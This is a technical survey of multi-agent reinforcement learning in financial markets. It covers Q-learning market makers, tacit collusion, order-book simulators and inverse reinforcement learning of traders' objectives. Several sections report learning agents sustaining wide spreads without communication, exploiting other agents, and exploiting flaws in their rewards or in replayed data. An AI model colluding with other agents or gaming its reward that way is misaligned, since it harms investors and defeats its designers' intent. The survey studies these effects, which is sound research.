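# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in financial markets: simulation, inferring traders' objectives, and tacit collusion

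## What are learning agents, and what would it mean for them to collude?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or agent, receives numerical rewards for its actions and comes to favour those that have earned the highest rewards. In finance, the environment is a market and the agents are traders. Researchers build artificial markets partly to simulate traders that adapt when conditions change, and partly to see what happens when learning programs compete. A related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the objective that best explains a trader's recorded orders.

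Programs that each maximise their own profit may end up charging more than competition would allow, even though nobody told them to and they exchange no messages. Experiments with simulated sellers of ordinary goods made this possibility well known, and it accounts for much of the interest in the subject. Whether such an outcome counts as collusion is hard to settle because it depends on what the programs have learned to do as well as on what they charge.

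### The order book and the market maker

A limit order book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell an asset, ranked by price. According to the survey *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010), more than half of the world's financial markets used one. A trader who submits a limit order names a price and waits for someone to accept it. A market order trades immediately against the best offers already in the book. A limit order may get a better price than a market order, but it may never trade.

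The highest price among the waiting buy orders is the bid, the lowest among the waiting sell orders is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. The mid price is halfway between the bid and the ask. In an example from Gould and colleagues, the bid is $1.50 and the ask is $1.53, so the spread is three cents. If a trader places a new order to buy three lots at $1.51, nobody is selling at that price, so the order joins the book and narrows the spread to two cents. An order to buy three lots at up to $1.55 would instead have traded immediately, used up everything on sale at $1.53 and left the ask at $1.54. Prices move in steps of a fixed minimum size, called the tick. Electronic books usually rank orders by price and then by time, so the earliest order at a given price trades first.

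A market maker quotes a buying and a selling price together and earns the gap between them, called the spread. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that high-frequency trading firms had taken over this business on most venues by the late 2000s. The typical market maker has therefore been an algorithm for years, though not necessarily one that learns. The spread pays the market maker for its services and its risks, since it may be left holding inventory it doesn't want or may trade with people who know more about the asset's value. Some spread would therefore remain even under fierce competition, so a wide spread is weak evidence of collusion unless we know what the competitive spread would have been.

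Take, purely as an illustration, two market makers, A and B, who face 100 trades in every period. Each quotes a margin of either 2 or 3 ticks per trade. The lower quote takes all the trades, and equal quotes split them evenly. There are no costs and no inventory risk. The profits per period, in ticks, are:

| | B quotes 2 | B quotes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A quotes 2** | A 100, B 100 | A 200, B 0 |
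| **A quotes 3** | A 0, B 200 | A 150, B 150 |

The winner-takes-all rule partly reflects how real markets match orders. Han (2021) also uses it in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, on the ground that a single incoming order matches only the best quotes. Han's model also charges market makers for changes in inventory, and wide spreads deter some investors from trading.

### How one agent learns

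Researchers usually model an agent's problem as a Markov decision process. In each period the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. The process is called Markov because the probabilities of each possible next state, known as transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action. In the illustration, the state could be the pair of quotes from the previous period, the action is a quote of 2 or 3, and the reward is the profit in ticks. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

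The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …, where each r is one period's reward and δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite over an endless future and gives earlier rewards more weight. With δ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets δ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. Under this interpretation, an interaction with δ = 0.95 is expected to last about 20 periods, or two seconds if each period is a tenth of a second.

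If the agent knew the transition probabilities, it could compute the best policy directly. Q-learning is a way of managing without them. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every combination of state and action, and the entry estimates the discounted total that will follow from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each period the agent revises the entry it has just used:

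new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × highest Q in the next state]

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose A's old value for quoting 3 is 1000, the learning rate is 0.1, the reward is 150, the discount factor is 0.95 and the best value in the next state is 3000. The bracket is then 150 + 0.95 × 3000 = 3000, and the new value is 0.9 × 1000 + 0.1 × 3000 = 1200. Earning 150 ticks every period forever is also worth 150 / (1 − 0.95) = 3000 at that discount factor. The old estimate was far too low, and one update closed a tenth of the gap.

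An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never discover a better one, so agents have to experiment. In the simplest scheme, the agent picks a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Many studies shrink ε towards zero over time. Learning is slow because the agent updates only one entry each period. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave two simulated firms 15 possible prices and a memory of one period. Even this makes 225 states and 3,375 entries per agent, and learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. That would be far too slow for a shop that reprices every few days, but Han points out that it is much less of an obstacle in securities trading, where millions of interactions can happen quickly.

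### Several learners at once

When a single agent learns in a stable environment, Q-learning converges on the optimal policy under known conditions. An environment is stable if the same action in the same state always has the same odds of each outcome. It is no longer stable for that agent when a second agent is learning in it too.

Suppose B quotes 3 ticks with probability p. A can expect 150p from quoting 3 and 100 + 100p from quoting 2. While B is still choosing at random (p = 1/2), quoting 3 earns A 75 on average. If B has settled on 2, quoting 3 earns A nothing, and if B has settled on 3, it earns A 150. The rules of the market are the same in all three cases, and A may be looking at the same state each time. The payoff from quoting 3 changes because B's policy changes, and A cannot see B's policy.

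Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary non-stationarity, in which the environment itself changes, and notes that it gets worse the less agents know about one another's policies. The Markov property no longer holds for each agent, because what A observes no longer determines the probabilities of what happens next. Experimentation makes the problem worse, because A's random quotes add noise to the data B learns from.

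The common response is to use independent learning anyway, where each agent runs the update above and treats its rivals as part of the environment. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees in advance that the agents will converge, or that they will have learned good responses to each other if they do, so one has to run the simulation and check. Han proved a convergence theorem for market makers, but only for agents that have no memory and keep enough randomness in their choices.

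### What counts as competitive

To say that learning agents earn too much, we need to know what they would have earned under competition. The usual benchmark is a Nash equilibrium of the game played once, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In the illustration, if B quotes 3, A earns 200 by quoting 2 and 150 by quoting 3. If B quotes 2, A earns 100 by quoting 2 and nothing by quoting 3. A therefore does better by quoting 2 whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to quote 2 and earn 100 each. The opposite benchmark is the pair of quotes that maximises joint profit, which is for both to quote 3 and earn 150 each. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both quoted 3.

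The equilibrium depends on which quotes are available. In one of Han's examples, the market makers choose between spreads of 0.1 and 0.8. Each earns 0.4 if both choose the wide spread, and undercutting to 0.1 earns only 0.1. Both choosing the wide spread is therefore an equilibrium of the one-shot game, as is both choosing the narrow one, and it doesn't depend on threats of retaliation. When Han replaces the lower option with 0.41, undercutting earns 0.41 rather than 0.4, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. A simulation with a coarse set of prices can therefore produce wide spreads for reasons that have little to do with learning.

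Researchers often place an outcome between the two benchmarks with a profit index:

index = (learned profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the joint maximum. If A and B average 135 ticks each, it is (135 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.7. In this example, the index equals the share of periods in which both quote 3, because any other pair of quotes earns them 200 ticks in total. A small positive value is not necessarily a sign of collusion. Calvano and colleagues calculate that the index would reach about 0.12 in their set-up because the exact equilibrium price is missing from the grid and the agents use the next one up.

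### How a threat can keep the spread wide

Repetition changes what A and B can sustain. Suppose each adopts the following rule: quote 3 as long as both have always quoted 3, and after any breach quote 2 for ever. An agent that keeps to the rule earns 150 in every period, worth 150 / (1 − δ). If it undercuts, it earns 200 once and 100 in every later period, worth 200 + 100δ / (1 − δ). Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

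150 ≥ 200(1 − δ) + 100δ, that is, when δ ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.95, continuing to collude is worth 3000 and deviating is worth 2100. At δ = 0.4, the values are 250 and about 267, so collusion is no longer worthwhile. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once both are quoting 2, neither can do better by quoting anything else. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), includes both conditions, that the loss from punishment be large enough and that firms be willing to inflict it. It derives the same threshold of one half for two firms selling an identical product, and shows that the threshold rises to two thirds with three firms, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by undercutting. In the illustration, a third market maker would raise the threshold to 0.75.

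If discounting reflects only interest, δ is almost 1 over a one-second trading period, and impatience will rarely stop fast traders from colluding. In a learning agent, though, the programmer chooses δ. The calculation also doesn't show whether anyone would arrive at such a rule. It is an equilibrium at every discount factor for both traders to quote 2 forever, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little guidance on which equilibrium an industry will reach, which is a large part of the case for running simulations.

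A Q-learner could in principle store this rule in a very small table. With a memory of one period, there are four states, and the policy is to quote 3 if both agents quoted 3 in the last period and 2 otherwise. If A and B had both learned this rule at δ = 0.95, the entries for the state "both quoted 3" would be 3000 for staying at 3 and 2100 for undercutting, which includes the effect of the punishment that follows. An agent with no memory lacks these states, so it cannot base its quote on what its rival did.

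### High profits and tacit collusion

Most of this literature takes its definition of collusion from Harrington (2019), *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Firms collude when their strategies reward each firm for keeping to a supra-competitive outcome and punish it for departing. A supra-competitive outcome is a profit above the competitive benchmark (or, for a trader executing a large order, a cost below it), whatever the cause. Collusion produces high prices, but they can have other causes, and Harrington gives the example of a price floor that firms have lobbied a government to impose. Collusion is tacit when firms sustain it without agreement or communication.

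Two versions of the illustration produce the same profits, but only the first involves collusion. In the first, A and B have learned the rule of permanent reversion. In the second, each quotes 3 in every state because its table undervalues undercutting. This could happen if each tried a quote of 2 mostly in periods when the other was also at 2, recorded about 100 for it, and then stopped experimenting. In both versions, each agent earns 150 a period and the profit index is 1. If A is forced to quote 2 for a single period, B drops to 2 and stays there in the first version. In the second, B continues to quote 3 and A earns 200. If A kept undercutting, it would earn 200 every period, worth 4000 at δ = 0.95, compared with the 3000 it gets by quoting 3. Neither agent in the second version corrects this mistake, because neither tries undercutting.

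Researchers use the term less consistently than this. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) counts at least three related phenomena under the label, including the "spurious" collusion of agents without memory. Some researchers avoid the word. Han writes of cooperation, because most of the market makers in the study lack the memory needed to punish deviations. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) reports two trading programs whose behaviour came very close to the joint optimum, but does not call this tacit collusion, because the set-up gave no way to see whether a deviation would bring punishment.

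Investors pay 3 ticks in either case, but the cause could affect how long they go on paying them. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon discard programs that grossly fail to optimise, whereas a pair that punishes deviations could last. This is a strong argument, but it assumes that somebody notices the failure. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same pricing game and again found high prices. A forced one-period price cut did not pay in 92 per cent of the pairs, which looks like effective punishment. Yet the best possible reply to each partner's fixed policy, which they also computed, raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Most of those pairs fit neither version of the illustration, because the partner's response made the simple price cut unprofitable but a better deviation was available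 and untried.

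## How do learning agents simulate a financial market?

The usual way to test a trading strategy is to run it on historical data, which traders call backtesting or market replay. The simplest version fills every trade at the mid price or the last recorded price, which is too generous because a real buyer pays the ask and a large buyer pays more. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019), Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues built a better version. They fed an hour of recorded order messages, 86,615 in all, into a matching engine, the software that pairs incoming orders with those already in the order book. The strategy sent its own orders into the same book.

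In one example order book, the best bid is $585.33, and 200 shares are for sale at each of $585.94, $585.98 and $586.10. A market order for 400 shares uses up the first two levels at an average of $585.96 and leaves the best ask at $586.10. A replay through a matching engine gets this trade right but not what follows, because the next recorded message arrives exactly as it did on a day when nobody bought those 400 shares. A real market maker might have taken the purchase as a sign of good news and raised both quotes.

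Learning programs are especially vulnerable to this problem because they search for anything that earns a reward. Balch and colleagues warn that a strategy trained on replay may learn to exploit price patterns that would not exist in a market that responded to its trades. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, Ma and Huang (2025) keep the historical data but train the agent for the worst case within a set of plausible price reactions. This offers some protection, but it cannot show how other traders would react.

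An interactive simulation replaces the recorded orders with programs that watch the book and respond to it. This allows experiments that are impossible on a real exchange. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) point out in *ABIDES* that nobody can both buy and not buy a million shares of IBM at ten o'clock on the same morning and compare the results. In their simulator, a researcher can run the same day twice, with and without the order. Each agent has its own stream of random numbers, so an extra draw by one agent doesn't shift the draws of the others, and any change in their behaviour comes from the order. But the other traders are invented, and Balch and colleagues concede that it is unclear how realistic such a market is.

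### One step of a simulation

In the simulator that Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JaxMARL-HFT*, describe, each step runs as follows:

1. Each agent receives an observation, such as the spread and its own inventory, and picks an action from a short menu. One of the market maker's menus has eight options, including not trading and quoting two ticks away from the best price on both sides.
2. The simulator turns the actions into order messages. It also cancels the agent's unfilled orders from the previous step, unless the new order has the same price.
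3. It shuffles the agents' messages, so that none has a systematic speed advantage, and adds a batch of historical messages behind them.
4. The matching engine processes all the messages and records the trades.
5. The simulator computes each agent's reward and its next observation.

The agents gather experience over many steps, often in thousands of copies of the market at once, before updating their policies. An order book has far too many possible states for a Q-learning table, so the agents use neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one state to similar ones.

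Much of the recent work trains these networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each agent has one network that gives every action a probability and another that estimates how much reward to expect. If an action earns more than expected, the update makes it more likely. PPO limits the size of the change. Let ρ be the action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be the advantage, meaning the reward obtained minus the reward expected. The agent then maximises the average of

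min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.10 and did better than expected gains nothing more from this objective once its probability reaches 0.12. Rewards in trading are noisy, and without the limit a lucky batch of trades could push the policy a long way in the wrong direction. When several agents learn independently in this way, the moving target problem remains.

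### The traders and their rewards

Most simulations include background traders that follow fixed rules and receive no reward. The simplest are zero-intelligence traders, which place orders at random, though some versions forbid orders that would lose money immediately. Balch and colleagues use hundreds of such agents, each with a noisy estimate of the asset's value. *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) uses more elaborate rules, under which background orders arrive more often after recent trades and an adjustable share of them responds to gaps between the market price and the asset's true value.

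The learning agents usually have one of three roles, and the table gives a typical reward for each. The market maker's reward is a simplified form of one that Mohl and colleagues use, and the other two come from *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025).

| Agent | Task | Reward in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker | Quote buying and selling prices | Shares bought × (mid − price paid) + shares sold × (price received − mid) + inventory × change in mid |
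| Execution agent | Buy a fixed quantity by a deadline | −(shares bought × price) − φ × (shares still to buy)², with a final penalty of γ × (shares never bought)² |
| Informed trader | Profit from knowing the true value v | Shares bought × (v − price) |

A market maker that buys 10 shares at one tick below the mid earns 10 ticks. If the mid then falls three ticks while it holds the shares, it loses 30. This happens often when the sellers know more than the market maker does, which economists call adverse selection. To discourage speculation, some versions of the reward count inventory losses in full but only part of any gains. Some subtract a further penalty that grows with the square of the inventory.

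The researcher chooses the execution agent's penalties for waiting (φ) and for failing (γ). A higher φ makes the agent buy sooner.

Informed traders make the market maker's job harder, but they also move the price towards the asset's value. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin found that informed orders hurt learning market makers most when the market as a whole was poorly informed. As the informed share rose, the market makers' profits tended to recover, though unevenly.

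### From one learner to several

In ABIDES, a simulator that Byrd and colleagues released in 2019 and formally published in 2020, a central program called the kernel delivers every message in order of arrival, with nanosecond resolution, instead of using fixed time steps. Each agent has its own network delay and thinking time, so a slow agent's order may reach the exchange after the price has moved. ABIDES can simulate tens of thousands of agents. Karpe, Fang and colleagues (2020) used it to train an execution agent in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation*, and could also load it with historical order-book data to reproduce a past trading period.

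*ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) then gave ABIDES a standard interface for reinforcement learning. A special agent pauses the simulation, passes an observation and a reward to the learning program, and returns the program's action to the market. Only one agent can learn at a time.

Lussange, Lazarevich and colleagues (2019), in *Stock market microstructure inference via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, simulated a stock market in which every trader learns. Each trader uses one learning algorithm to forecast the price and another to place orders, and learns how much to rely on past prices versus its own estimate of the company's value. They calibrated the model to London Stock Exchange data from 2007 to 2018. Each step in the model is a whole trading day, so it cannot be used to study what market makers do from second to second.

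Adding more learners to ABIDES-gym is difficult because, if two agents could each pause the simulation, the second might see an order book that already contained the first one's order for the same period. It would then learn to exploit information it should not have. Cheridito and colleagues solved this in ABIDES-MARL by letting a single non-trading agent pause the market and collect everyone's observations before anyone acts. The traders then submit their orders simultaneously, and the market makers see the total before they quote.

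They tested the system against the Kyle model, a standard theory from 1985 in which an informed trader's orders gradually reveal what the asset is worth. They first restricted the agents to linear rules taken from the theory. The informed trader's order was proportional to the gap between value and price, and the market makers' price changes were proportional to total orders. With 20 market makers, the gap halved every two to four periods, much as the theory suggests. This agreement depended on the restriction, because when the agents could choose orders and quotes freely, prices in the market with 20 market makers often drifted to the edge of the permitted range.

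A second experiment is more relevant to the case for interactive simulation. Many execution formulas assume that an order of a given size always has the same effect on the price. When that was true, a learning agent found almost exactly the schedule derived mathematically. Cheridito and colleagues then had an execution agent buy 1,000 units over 20 periods from market makers that had learned their quotes. With linear rules, a schedule based on fixed price effects did worse than buying equal amounts in every period, in all 12 configurations. The agent that had trained alongside the market makers did worse than equal amounts in ten configurations and bought nothing in the other two. The researchers' explanation is that the other agents had learned to exploit that agent.

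The costs are not realistic. In one configuration, buying equal amounts meant paying on average 75 per cent more than the opening price, or about 1,225 for an asset worth 1,000. The experiment is good evidence that a schedule can fail once others adapt, but it gives little indication of how much that would cost in a real market.

### Learning on recorded orders

Conventional systems run the market on ordinary processors (CPUs) and train the networks on graphics processors (GPUs), so data has to travel between the two. JAX-LOB, an order-book simulator from 2023, put the matching engine on the GPU as well. Mohl and colleagues extended it to several learning agents in JaxMARL-HFT. Without learning, JaxMARL-HFT ran about 351,000 steps a second with one historical message per step and one agent of each of two types, compared with about 3,000 for ABIDES-gym and 11,000 for PyMarketSim, another market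 simulator. With learning included, it was roughly 5 to 35 times faster with one agent of each type, and 200 to 240 times faster with ten. Neither of the other two tools could train ten agents at once, so the 200 to 240 times figure compares JaxMARL-HFT with a version of itself that runs the market on CPUs.

The extra speed let Mohl and colleagues train a market maker and an execution agent on a year of Amazon orders, about 400 million. The execution agent's costs were up to 0.2 ticks lower than those of a strategy that spreads its orders evenly over time. The market maker lost about 0.2 ticks on average and usually chose not to trade, but it still did better than a standard formula for setting quotes. Mohl and colleagues suspect that cancelling orders at each step hurt the market maker because it kept losing its place in the queue.

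In JaxMARL-HFT, the learning agents respond to one another, but the recorded orders stay the same whatever the agents do, a problem it shares with backtesting. ABIDES-MARL lets every trader affect the price, but all of its orders are simulated. Neither can fully show a researcher how a market would react to a new strategy.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) used JaxMARL-HFT to study Polymarket, an exchange for contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The event here was a rise in the price of bitcoin over five minutes. On a day outside the training data, the original market maker lost 46.1 ticks per episode. A version with more information, a wider choice of quotes and a cap on inventory lost 9.6.

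Lejmi then divided the job between two agents. One set the quotes and earned the spread, while the other managed the inventory and took its gains and losses. This design did worst of all, losing 72.3 ticks, because the first agent was rewarded for trades whose losses fell on the second. When the quoting agent's reward also accounted for price moves after its trades, the loss fell to 5.9 ticks, and the best variant lost 4.3.

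The best variant also traded the least, but lower volume doesn't explain the whole improvement. By a rough calculation from the reported volumes, the loss per unit traded fell from about 3.3 ticks in the original to 0.8. Lejmi trained each configuration only once, so small differences between them may be luck. Polymarket publishes only the total quantity at each price, so Lejmi had to reconstruct the individual orders and the queue that determines who trades first.

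### Checking a simulation against real markets

Researchers usually judge a simulated market by whether it reproduces stylised facts, which are statistical patterns that recur across assets and periods. One is that returns have fat tails, meaning extreme price moves are much more common than a normal distribution implies. Lussange and colleagues report that the tails roughly follow a power law with an exponent between 2 and 4, so doubling the size of a large move makes it 4 to 16 times rarer. Under a normal distribution, a move of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than a move of three.

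Volatility also clusters. A large move in either direction makes another large move more likely soon afterwards, although its direction remains hard to predict. A third pattern is price impact. Larger orders tend to move the price further, though less than in proportion to their size. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for the slope that relates the logarithm of the price change to the logarithm of volume. At 0.5, four times the volume moves the price twice as far.

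A simulation that fails these tests is probably missing something important. Passing them is weaker evidence that a simulation is realistic, partly because researchers also use the same facts to design simulators, as *Limit Order Book Simulations* (2024) notes. Finding a pattern in the output proves little if the designer built it into the model. The problem is worse in a system like JaxMARL-HFT, where most orders come from a real market and carry its statistics whatever the learning agents do.

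Very different traders can also produce similar patterns. *Get Real* (2019) cites earlier work in which traders who placed orders at random reproduced realistic prices, spreads and market impact. The rules of the order book may therefore explain much of the realism. Ishbulatov (2026), in *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, replies that random traders do not reproduce fat tails or volatility clustering, which would make these better tests of traders' behaviour. The evidence on market impact is mixed, since Mohl and colleagues cite a later study suggesting that it may require more intelligent agents. *Get Real* found that a more varied mix of traders came closer to real markets, and concluded that agents which learn as they trade might be necessary.

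Calibration, or adjusting a simulator's settings until its output fits the data, doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (2021) compared 17 configurations with a simulated market whose true settings were known. The configurations that passed its statistical test largely matched the true market on the realism measures, and the rejected ones differed more. The method helps rule out bad settings but leaves a set of acceptable models. Some settings also have no obvious counterpart in market data. Lussange (2019), in *Stock price formation*, found that the agents' learning rates affected the stability of the whole market, but price charts don't show real traders' learning rates.

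Comparing simulated traders directly with real ones would be better, but Byrd and colleagues point out that researchers generally lack data detailed enough to identify individual traders and do not know what those traders were trying to achieve.

### The limits of hand-written rewards

Byrd and colleagues built ABIDES partly to answer the economist Daniel Friedman, who had objected that researchers must specify the traders' strategies in a simulated market. Learning agents find their own strategies, but researchers must still specify their rewards, and small choices in how they do so can determine the result.

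A penalty on inventory is smallest when the market maker holds nothing, so it encourages the agent not to trade. When Lejmi removed the "no trade" option from the original market maker's menu, the agent placed most of its quotes several ticks outside a book only two ticks wide, where nobody would accept them. There was no second market maker to collude with, though someone who saw only the wide quotes might suspect collusion.

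The market makers in ABIDES-MARL have a different reward from the one in the table, and this reward rules out some results in advance. Each market maker's reward is the number of units it fills multiplied by the difference between its own quote and the common price at which everyone trades. Suppose an order to buy 30 units arrives, and A quotes 60 ticks above the previous price while B quotes 30. The simulator gives more of the order to the better quote, so A fills 10 units and B fills 20. The common price is the average of the quotes weighted by units filled, which is 40 ticks above the previous price. A's reward is 10 × (60 − 40) = 200, and B's is 20 × (30 − 40) = −200.

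The rewards sum to zero whatever the two agents quote, so this simulation could never show market makers profiting together from wide spreads. In this example, the reward also favours the agent that offered the buyer the worse price. When Cheridito and colleagues removed the informed trader, the market makers quickly moved their quotes against the execution agent. They attribute this to the execution agent's predictable buying and to the market makers no longer facing adverse selection, but the reward may also have contributed.

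Hand-written rewards are still useful for studying what agents with a stated objective would do, and a researcher can vary the objective to see whether the result holds. They are less reliable for predicting what existing traders would do, because the penalties for holding inventory or missing a deadline are guesses about those traders' preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to replace these guesses with estimates based on recorded orders.

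## How can a trader's objective be inferred from its trades?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from a record of what an agent did in each state, looking for a reward function that would explain those actions. Each entry in the record is called a demonstration. For a trader, a demonstration might contain the state of the order book, the trader's inventory and the order it sent.

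Imitation learning fits a policy directly to recorded states and actions, without inferring the trader's objective, but the copied policy gives little guidance once the market changes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of econometrics that estimates people's preferences from their choices over time. One example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which had varied so little that past behaviour could not show what a tax cut would do. Economists instead estimated what car buyers wanted and simulated their choices under a lower tax. A regulator who wants to know how market makers would respond to a larger tick size faces much the same problem.

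### Many rewards explain the same trades

A reward of zero in every state makes every policy optimal, so it explains any record at all. Doubling every reward also leaves the best action unchanged. A less obvious ambiguity comes from reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed as a way to speed up learning. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number. The shaped reward is

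new reward = old reward + δΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where δ is the discount factor. Over several periods, most of the added terms cancel. After two periods they come to

[δΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + δ[δΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = δ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

and after T periods to δᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero in every final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence its starting state. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, the value of every policy shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

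The reward of a trader who starts with no inventory and must end with none could be its cash flow in each period, or that cash flow plus the change in the value of its inventory at the mid price. With no discounting, the second reward is a shaped version of the first, with inventory × mid price as the potential.

| Period | Trade | Mid price at end | Cash flow | Inventory value at end | Cash flow + change in inventory value |
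|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys 10 at 99 | 100 | −990 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | None | 103 | 0 | 1,030 | 30 |
| 3 | Sells 10 at 102 | 103 | 1,020 | 0 | −10 |
| Total | | | 30 | | 30 |

The two totals agree for any sequence of trades that starts and ends with no inventory, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. Someone who sees only the orders cannot tell which reward the trader is maximising. The market maker's reward in Mohl and colleagues' simulator, in the simplified form given earlier, is the second kind. This reward is easier to learn from because the agent gets credit for a cheap purchase at once, instead of recording a loss of 990 and waiting for the sale.

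The equivalence depends on how trading ends and how inventory is valued. If the trader could keep its shares at the end, every purchase would count as a pure loss under a reward based on cash flow alone. With discounting, the inventory value at the end of each period has to be multiplied by the discount factor δ, otherwise the reward includes a small bonus for holding shares. Counting only part of any inventory gain, as some market-making rewards do, changes the optimal behaviour. If the mid price is equally likely to rise or fall by 3 ticks and only half of a gain counts, holding a share lowers the reward by 0.75 ticks on average, although its expected effect on cash is zero.

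Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, potential-based shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Adding more traders does not remove the ambiguity, since *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping also leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged.

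Shaping does no harm if the aim is only to reproduce behaviour in the same market. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows how it can fail elsewhere. Suppose a share's mid price has been rising by an average of 3 ticks a period, and IRL returns a reward that credits the trader with 3 ticks for every share it holds. In that market, this reward explains the trader's behaviour as well as cash flow does. If the price then starts falling by 3 ticks a period, a trader who buys at the mid and sells at the mid one period later loses 3 ticks a share. The inferred reward still shows a gain of 3, so a simulation based on it would predict buying. The error arises because the reward contains the old market's average price change, whereas a reward calculated from actual price changes would have adjusted.

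The trading record also gives no information about states the trader never reached. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that two reward functions may agree on all the observed behaviour and differ only in such states. For example, a year of trades made in calm markets is compatible with many different attitudes to a crash.

Researchers have to add assumptions to infer a single objective. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state, for example by assuming that not trading pays zero. This is plausible for a trader with no inventory, but doubtful for one that holds a large position and dislikes the risk. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give false predictions of behaviour in a changed environment. They also cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021)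 that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its reward up to a constant. A change in tick size might provide the second environment, if the trader kept the same objective and had time to adapt.

### Noisy choice and the fitting loop

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the most widely used form of IRL, assumes that traders are more likely to take better actions but don't always take the best one. If it assumed they always did, a single odd order would rule out every reward that made some other action strictly better, and real trading records contain many odd orders.

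The case of a single decision shows where the formula comes from. Each action a has a measurable feature φ(a), such as the inventory it would leave, and the record gives the average of that feature. Many sets of probabilities p(a) would produce the same average. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most random of them, the one with the highest −Σ p(a) log p(a), because it adds the least to what the data show. Let θ be the multiplier on the constraint that the averages match, and μ the multiplier on the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

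−log p(a) − 1 + θφ(a) + μ = 0, and therefore p(a) = exp(θφ(a)) / Σ exp(θφ(b))

where exp(x) is e to the power x and the sum runs over all available actions b. The multiplier θ now acts as the weight on the feature in a reward function, θφ(a).

When decisions follow one another, the value of an action also includes its future consequences. Gleave and Toyer derive the general solution:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × expected V(next state)

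V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b))

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These resemble the equations behind Q-learning, except that V is a smoothed maximum. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, V is about 2.31 and the trader picks the better action 73 per cent of the time. If the values are 4 and 2, it does so 88 per cent of the time. Doubling the reward therefore changes the predicted behaviour, which removes the ambiguity about the reward's scale. Shaping remains undetectable because it lowers V and the Q of every action in the state by the same amount, Φ(s), leaving the action probabilities unchanged.

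The word "causal" means that each choice may depend only on what the trader knew at the time. An earlier version of the method measured the randomness of whole sequences of states and actions, which can give wrong results when outcomes depend on luck. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can take a safe route to a reward of 1 or a shortcut that leads to 1 or −100 with equal probability. The earlier version treats the lucky outcome almost as if the agent could choose it for a small penalty, so it may predict that the agent would prefer the shortcut. A trader's limit order may or may not fill, so the same mistake could make a cautious trader appear to seek risk.

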